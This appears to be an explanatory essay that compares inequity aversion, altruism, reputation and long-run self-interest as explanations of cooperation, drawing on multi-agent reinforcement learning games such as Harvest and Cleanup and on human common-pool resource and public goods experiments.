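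Learning agents behaved similarly. In one version of Harvest, five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. When Demir and colleagues gave these agents Hughes and colleagues' inequity aversion, the low earners' envy penalty was so large that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. With McKee and colleagues' 45° target, the low earners instead attacked the high earners, removing them from the game for 25 steps and narrowing the earnings gap.

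Demir and colleagues address this by rescaling each agent's smoothed reward, so that 0 is the lowest it has had and 1 is the highest, and comparing the rescaled rewards. In the prisoners' case, this kind of rescaling puts both at 0.67 when they cooperate, so neither feels envy or guilt. Demir and colleagues also strengthen envy and guilt by a factor that can differ between types of agent, and let agents learn about others' rewards only from those they can see. With these changes, agents of both types cooperated more in Harvest. In Coins, a two-player game where a player who takes the other's coin gains less than the other loses, agents learned to take only their own coins.

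Bland and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to think people make a similar adjustment, because unequal rewards from mutual cooperation didn't make participants cooperate less. But rescaling also assumes something about what people are entitled to. A farmer with poor land who has his best harvest ever would count as equal to a rich neighbor having hers, however large the difference between the two harvests. That may help them cooperate, but it also removes any objection to the difference itself.

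### Adding altruism to fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a paper they posted in July 2026, combine concern for the other player's reward with concern for equality. For two agents with positive rewards, utility is

(w × own^ρ + (1 − w) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where w is the weight on one's own reward. When ρ is 1, this is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values of ρ penalize inequality more.

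In Cleanup they used w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. An agent with these values has a utility of 10 if both agents earn 10. Its utility is about 7.1 if it earns 15 and the other earns 5, and about 11.1 if it earns 5 and the other earns 15. It would therefore accept earning much less than the other for the other's sake. An agent with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences would never choose this over an equal split of the same total. But the agent's utility is only 3.4 if the other takes all 20, so it won't sacrifice everything.

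Wei and colleagues also changed the timing. Their agents learn from the rewards each player receives after an action, whereas Hughes and colleagues' agents compare rewards already received. Wang and colleagues had also tried a forward-looking version, which used agents' own predictions of future reward, but found it worse and less stable than the backward-looking one. Wei and colleagues avoid relying on such predictions by waiting until the rewards have arrived and then working backwards.

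They tested pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where attempts to clean failed half the time. Both agents learned to clean in 9 of 10 training runs, compared with 2 of 10 for inequity-averse agents. In the normal version, the difference was smaller, at 6 runs to 3. The next table shows the total reward per step.

| What agents care about | Cleanup (harder version) | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
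| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| The average reward of both agents | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Their own reward | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Inequity aversion came last in Harvest, below pure selfishness. However, those figures come from a single random seed, and pairs may not need the same motives as groups of five. Wei and colleagues also found that their agents tended not to punish free riders. All the agents in the experiment had the same preferences, so they might do worse against selfish partners.

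### An explanation of people or a way to train agents

Hughes and colleagues wanted to understand what helps people cooperate and to build agents that behave similarly. Their results support the aim of building agents better than the aim of understanding people.

Some of the agents' behavior looks human. In three small games modeled on the dictator game, two agents were in separate rooms, and one could press a button to give apples away or to remove apples from a richer neighbor. Selfish agents never pressed it. Agents with guilt gave apples away, in one game reducing their own reward, and envious agents destroyed the richer agent's apples without gaining anything. The waste caused by fines in Harvest also resembles the early rounds of human punishment experiments. But the guilt and envy were built into the agents, so the button games mainly confirm that the formula still works as intended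 with smoothed rewards.

An explanation of human cooperation should work with roughly the same preferences from one game to the next, as Fehr and Schmidt's was meant to. The learning agents don't meet that standard. Guilt led them to cooperate in Cleanup, while envy did so in Harvest. When Demir and colleagues searched for the best values in their own games, they chose an envy weight, α, of 0.05 for Coins and 3 for Harvest. Someone training agents can tune α for each game, but a person's envy is unlikely to increase sixtyfold between two games about collecting things.

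The agents also see everyone's smoothed reward at every step, so they know much more about each other than a farmer knows about his neighbors' harvests. They compare only rewards, so an agent that happened to find apples provokes as much envy as one that got the same reward by stripping an area bare. People who punish theft more readily than bad luck are responding to more than the difference in rewards.

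The simulations show that a fairly simple dislike of inequality can be enough for self-interested learners to solve some dilemmas in which the damage comes later. This dislike is therefore a possible explanation of human cooperation. To show that it is the actual explanation, researchers would have to measure people's preferences, then check whether agents with the same preferences behave as people do.

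Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, made an early attempt at this. They used data from 40 people who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery for themselves and a partner, and rated their happiness during the task. They estimated a guilt weight of 1.118 from how much worse people felt about a partner's loss when they had made the choice themselves. Agents trained with this weight chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human figure of 48.4%, while agents without guilt chose it 10.1% of the time.

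The match is probably a coincidence. The estimate has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt at all and with a weight more than ten times as high. It is also measured in points on a happiness scale, and there is no obvious reason the same number should be right for a penalty in units of reward. Mehta and Shah trained only one set of agents for each weight, in a game where today's choice doesn't affect what is available tomorrow.

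## How people sustain cooperation in changing environments

Researchers have also studied people in games where the players' actions change what is left to share. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010), groups of five harvested tokens from a computer grid of 841 cells. Each player moved a figure around the grid and pressed the space bar to collect a token, worth 2 cents. How fast tokens grew back depended on how many were left, much as in the Harvest game for learning agents.

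Each period lasted four minutes and began with 210 tokens. Players who grabbed everything they could would collect little more than 210 as a group, then face an empty screen. They could expect about 665 if they kept about half the cells full until near the end and then picked everything.

Each of the 33 groups played six periods. In three periods, players could neither communicate nor punish. In the other three, they could chat by text before the period, pay one token during it to take two from another player, or do both. Half of the treatments began with the three restricted periods and half ended with them. The table shows the harvests that the paper's regression implies for groups that began with the restricted periods, without subtracting tokens lost to punishment.

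| What players could do | First such period | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither chat nor punish | 289 | 279 | 269 |
| Punish only | 289 | 276 | 263 |
| Chat only | 407 | 424 | 442 |
| Chat and punish | 411 | 416 | 420 |

Regrowth could have added about 455 tokens to the original 210. By their third period, groups that could only chat were getting about half of those extra tokens, and groups that could neither chat nor punish were getting 13%. The groups with neither option emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and they did so faster in the second and third periods than in the first because practice had made them better at harvesting.

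Players used the chat mostly to agree on when and where to harvest. A common plan was for everyone to wait a set time before picking anything. Groups that started with chat alone earned about as much after losing it, so they seem to have kept to their agreements.

Punishment alone didn't help. It had almost no effect on the harvest in the regression, and a comparison of the first and last three periods shows that earnings fell when players gained the option to punish. Janssen and colleagues suggest that a player who lost two tokens couldn't tell whether it was for harvesting too much, too fast or in the wrong place. Punished players slowed down if their group had been able to chat, but otherwise behaved no differently from anyone else.

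Punishment may even have weakened agreements. Groups that started with both options harvested less once they lost them, but only if they had punished someone. But the groups that punished may have had more players who broke agreements, so this doesn't show that punishment caused the decline.

Inequity aversion doesn't explain the punishment very well. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player who is level with the rest of the group has no reason to punish alone at this price, since she would end up behind them. Yet players punished someone in half of the periods in which they could. When asked why, those who hadn't been able to chat mentioned players who went too fast or had too many tokens, while those who had chatted mainly mentioned broken agreements. The objection to having too many tokens sounds like a complaint about inequality, but breaking an agreement is a different offence from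 having more than others.

The experiment separates the effect of chat from that of punishment, but it can't show why chat works. Talking may have taught players how the tokens grew, made them more confident in each other, helped them coordinate or made them feel like a group.

### When wealth carries over

A group that emptied the grid could start again with 210 tokens in the next period. Gächter, Mengel and colleagues (2017) removed this fresh start in *Growth and inequality in public good provision*. Their groups of four played a public goods game for 10 or 15 rounds, and the tokens a player held at the end of one round became her endowment for the next. Everyone started with 20 tokens, and each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to every member of the group. If all four contributed everything, their combined wealth grew by half every round, from 80 tokens to more than 3,000 by round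 ten.

Selfish players who reason back from the last round should still contribute nothing. But growth makes gambling on other people's cooperation much more attractive. Gächter and colleagues calculate that in a ten-round game, a selfish player should contribute at first if she thinks there is about a 3% chance that the other three are conditional cooperators. Without growth, the chance would have to be roughly 20%.

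In groups that couldn't punish, cooperation grew or declined depending on how we measure it. Average contributions rose from about 10 tokens in the first round, whereas in ordinary public goods games they fall. But players also got richer, and contributions fell as a share of what they had, from 55% to about 35% by round eight and to between 10% and 20% by the end of the 15-round games.

In other groups, members could pay 1 token to take 3 from someone. They contributed a larger share, around 60%, but the groups did not reliably end up richer.

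| Group's final wealth in tokens | 10 rounds, no punishment | 10 rounds, punishment | 15 rounds, no punishment | 15 rounds, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest group | 158 | 0 | 155 | 0 |
| Median group | 299 | 143 | 422 | 248 |
| Average | 440 | 540 | 1,503 | 713 |
| Richest group | 1,663 | 2,724 | 8,687 | 5,096 |

Punishing early is expensive when wealth can grow, because a token destroyed in round one could have become 38 by the end of round ten if everyone had contributed fully. The poorer groups punished mostly in early rounds, while the richer ones punished more in later rounds.

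Free riding also gave players more power to punish. Someone who kept her tokens in the first round was richer than the contributors in the second, so she could punish them harder than they could punish her. Greater inequality after the first round was correlated with lower final wealth in groups with punishment (−0.47), but not in groups without it.

This suggests that people may react badly to inequality. To test that, Gächter and colleagues ran a version of the game that divided the group's wealth equally before every round. Contributions rose, especially with punishment. But equal division also changed the incentives, because each player got back a quarter of any growth her contribution produced. In the early rounds, this gave even selfish players a reason to contribute.

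A newer experiment with 648 people in Wuhan also leaves people's motives unclear. In *Redistribution, Growth, and Inequality*, Cartwright, Horvath and colleagues (2026) taxed everyone's wealth after each round and shared the revenue equally. A 50% tax reduced inequality without necessarily slowing growth, and people who could vote on the tax increasingly chose higher rates. They may have done so because they liked equality, or because they saw that the tax made contributing cheaper. A player who contributes a token starts the next round 0.625 tokens poorer without the tax, but only 0.25 tokens poorer with the 50% tax.

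### Strategies that ignore the past

If a fisher finds few fish, he can respond to the low stock alone or also consider who caused it. Game theorists call a strategy Markov if it depends only on the current state. Players who use Markov strategies can't punish each other for past behavior, except by responding to its effect on the stock.

In *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, Vespa and Wilson (2017) studied which kind of strategy people use. Pairs of students started in a low prisoner's dilemma, moved to a high one if both cooperated, and returned to the low one only if both defected. After each round there was a 75% chance that the next would count.

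| Choices | Payoffs in the low game | Payoffs in the high game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 100, 100 | 200, 200 |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 30, 125 | 130, 280 |
| Both defect | 60, 60 | 190, 190 |

The only symmetric equilibrium in Markov strategies is to cooperate in the low game and defect in the high one. The players then move back and forth between the games and average 145 per round. They could get 200 each by reaching the high game and continuing to cooperate there, but only if each expects a defection to end the arrangement. A selfish player facing that threat expects a total of 800 from cooperating in the high game and about 734 from defecting.

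Most students aimed for the more cooperative outcome and took the past into account. About a fifth of the choice sequences matched the Markov equilibrium. Vespa and Wilson then stopped players' choices from affecting which game came next. In one version, the game changed at random times, and in another, it stayed the same throughout. Players cooperated substantially less in both.

This is strong evidence for long-run self-interest. The payoff tables were the same, so inequity aversion applied to each round's earnings does not obviously explain the drop. But the students lost one reason to cooperate, which was to reach the better game and stay there. *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games* (Vespa and Wilson, 2019) confirmed that people consider how their choices affect later states.

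People found it harder to cooperate in a game closer to a fishery. *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game* (Vespa, 2020) found that they struggled even when they had a lot to gain from cooperating. The most common behavior fitted Markov strategies, although these became less popular as the incentive to cooperate grew. The number of possible states may explain part of the difference from the two-game experiment. An earlier version of the two-game study, by Vespa and Wilson, found more Markov play when players could move through a richer set of states. When every round brings a new situation, players may find it harder to agree on what counts as cooperation or to recognize a defection.

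Some people may also be more willing than others to follow rules, whatever the payoffs. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* describes a harvesting game in which selfish players should preserve the stock if it grows back fast enough. In the laboratory, groups needed fast regrowth to succeed, but success also depended on having enough members who had shown, before the game, that they would follow a rule even when it left them worse off.

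### People playing Cleanup

Cleanup, the game in which agents must leave the orchard to clean a river, was a standard test for learning agents for years before anyone published data on how people play it. Google DeepMind researchers first reported such an experiment in 2021, and *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a revised analysis. In the experiment, 120 people in London played in groups of five. After several tutorials, each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes, and each point was worth half a penny.

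In seven of the episodes, players were identifiable. Each had a different color, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the remaining seven, the other players all looked the same, and each person saw only their own bar. Half the groups started with the identifiable episodes and half with the anonymous ones.

| Average per group and episode | Identifiable | Anonymous |
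|---|---|---|
| People: steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 |
| People: points earned | 1,227 | 982 |
| People: turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Learning agents: steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 |
| Learning agents: points earned | 604 | 339 |
| Learning agents: turn-taking score | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Identifiable groups cleaned 18% more and earned 25% more than anonymous groups. Anonymous groups still did 85% as much cleaning, so Hughes and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that "anonymity destroys human cooperation in this setting".

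Some of that cleaning may have been selfish, because in this version of the game a player may score more by cleaning if no one else will. When only one player did much cleaning, that player collected 150 apples' worth of points on average, compared with 110 each when nobody did. But players are tempted to leave the job to others, because a lone free rider among four cleaners got 466, while players in groups where all five cleaned got 372. Players chose for themselves how much to clean, so those who cleaned alone may also have differed in skill.

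Hughes and colleagues also found that successful groups took turns cleaning the river rather than dividing it into territories. They scored turn-taking from 0, when the same person makes every visit to the river, to 1, when all five players rotate in strict order. Groups with higher scores earned more, and turn-taking statistically accounted for 71 of the 245 extra points that identifiable groups earned.

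But the human scores are close to what chance would produce, so they aren't good evidence of an orderly rota. If each of the five players were equally likely to make each visit, the average score would be about 0.59, compared with 0.58 for the anonymous groups and 0.62 for the identifiable groups. A safer conclusion is that several people shared the job, and that groups earned more when the same person didn't keep going back. Since the researchers didn't assign groups to take turns, higher earnings could also have led people to share the job more.

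The comparison between conditions shows that removing anonymity helped, but not which part of the change mattered. The colors let players recognize one another, and the bars showed how much each person had cleaned. Players may have cleaned more to look good, since they reported caring more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.0 versus 1.8 on a seven-point scale). They may also have matched the others' contributions or used the bars to see when someone needed to clean.

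Punishment is another possibility. In both conditions, a player could spend 4 points to take 40 from someone else. With these amounts, Fehr and Schmidt's model implies that a contributor with an α above about 0.67 would punish a lone free rider without help from others, but only if she knows who the free rider is.

### Agents that care about their reputation

Hughes and colleagues built learning agents to reproduce the difference between the conditions. Each agent gets a reward for apples and a penalty that depends on its recent cleaning, c, and the group's average, c̄:

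penalty = α × max(c̄ − c, 0) + β × max(c − c̄, 0)

This formula resembles Fehr and Schmidt's but compares contributions instead of payoffs. The penalty for cleaning less than average is α, which the researchers interpret as concern for reputation. The smaller penalty, β, is for cleaning more than average while others free-ride. They set α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20. Since an agent that cleans less usually eats more, α here has roughly the same effect as guilt, or β, in the original model.

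In the anonymous condition, the researchers added a lot of noise to what agents could see of each other's contributions. The agents then cleaned less, earned less and took turns less, as people did.

Hughes and colleagues argue that agents driven by inequity aversion are very unlikely to respond to anonymity in this way. The inequity-averse agents built in 2018 react to the distribution of rewards, regardless of which agent has which reward. The argument seems right for those agents, which could always see everyone's smoothed rewards, but Hughes and colleagues didn't test it.

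The argument is weaker as evidence against inequity aversion in people. A person has to estimate how much the others are earning, which is harder when they all look the same and their cleaning is hidden. An envious person also can't punish the right player without knowing who is ahead. People who dislike inequality might therefore cooperate less when anonymous, for reasons that don't apply to the 2018 agents.

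The reputation model can also reproduce the drop in cooperation fairly easily, because its agents are motivated to keep up with the group's average contribution and the anonymous condition makes that average hard to see. Turn-taking is a better test because nobody programmed it in, but Hughes and colleagues themselves suggest that it is easier to learn than dividing up the river. A player who sees someone leave the river soon finds fewer apples, and can learn to go and clean. If turn-taking is easier to learn for this reason, agents with quite different motives might also learn it.

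A model can therefore match what groups do without being right about why people do it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) presented the same data as showing that a model of reputation had successfully predicted human behavior. The 2025 version of the paper is more careful. It states that other models might fit equally well and doesn't claim that reputation necessarily explains the human results.

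Each agent trained on 100 million steps of experience, whereas people did not improve significantly between their first and last episodes in either condition. People seem to have already had most of what they needed when they started, including any beliefs they held about doing their share.

### Rules that neighbors can check

The farmers around Valencia had centuries to work out how to share a resource, rather than the minutes given to players in these experiments. Ostrom compared many fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, and found that the lasting ones usually had people who monitored both the resource and its users. They also had graduated sanctions, light for a first offence and heavier for serious or repeated ones. The users could normally help to change the rules, and the rules suited local conditions.

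*Introducing Ecological Dynamics into Common-Pool Resource Experiments*, also by Janssen, reports that the rules of long-lasting systems tend to regulate where, when and how people harvest, rather than how much. Such rules are easier to enforce because anyone can see whether a boat is out on the wrong day or an irrigation gate is open out of turn. To enforce a limit on quantity, someone has to measure every catch and know how large the stock is.

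Rotation on the Valencian canals gave farmers a selfish reason to monitor each other. The farmer next in line wanted his water on time, so he was likely to be nearby and watching when his neighbor's turn ended. Catching a neighbor who kept taking water past his turn took little effort and didn't require the farmer to care about fairness in general.

The groups that chatted in Janssen and colleagues' experiment made a similar rule by agreeing to wait before harvesting. Such a rule also makes punishment easier to understand, because everyone knows what the offence is. This may be why punished players slowed down only when their group had been able to talk.

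Field studies can't isolate the effect of each rule, because successful communities differ from failed ones in many ways. Light fines might work because they warn people that others are watching, because they reassure the majority that free riders are punished, or because members of the communities that use them already trust each other. Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States* (2010) gives trust a central role and stresses that institutions have to fit their setting.

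### Which explanation fits best

Long-run self-interest has the clearest experimental support, since people cooperated more when their choices determined which game came next. But it doesn't determine which plan a group will follow. The players who emptied the token grid in 90 seconds would all have earned more by waiting, and they did much better once they could talk. Chat didn't change the payoffs or how the tokens grew, so it must have worked by changing what people understood, expected of each other or felt bound to do.

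The evidence for reputation is less direct. Players in Cleanup cooperated more when others could see who they were and how much they had cleaned. *Averting Depletion in a Two-Player Common Pool Resource Game* (Bonfrisco, Russell and colleagues, 2024) also links cooperation to being seen and expecting to meet again. But wanting a good reputation can be self-interested if people reward those who have one.

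Inequity aversion is the hardest of these explanations to judge, because neither the token-harvesting experiment nor the Cleanup experiment measured players' α and β. Since equal overharvesting creates no inequality, inequity aversion can't explain why chat helped players preserve the resource. It could still help explain why people keep an agreement, since a player who breaks it ends up with more than those who keep it.

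Researchers could test this by measuring people's α and β before they play Cleanup, then separately varying whether players can see one another's identities, contributions and earnings. If inequity aversion matters, people with a high β should clean more when they can see that they are ahead, even if they are anonymous. If reputation matters more, people should clean more when others can identify them, even if earnings are hidden.
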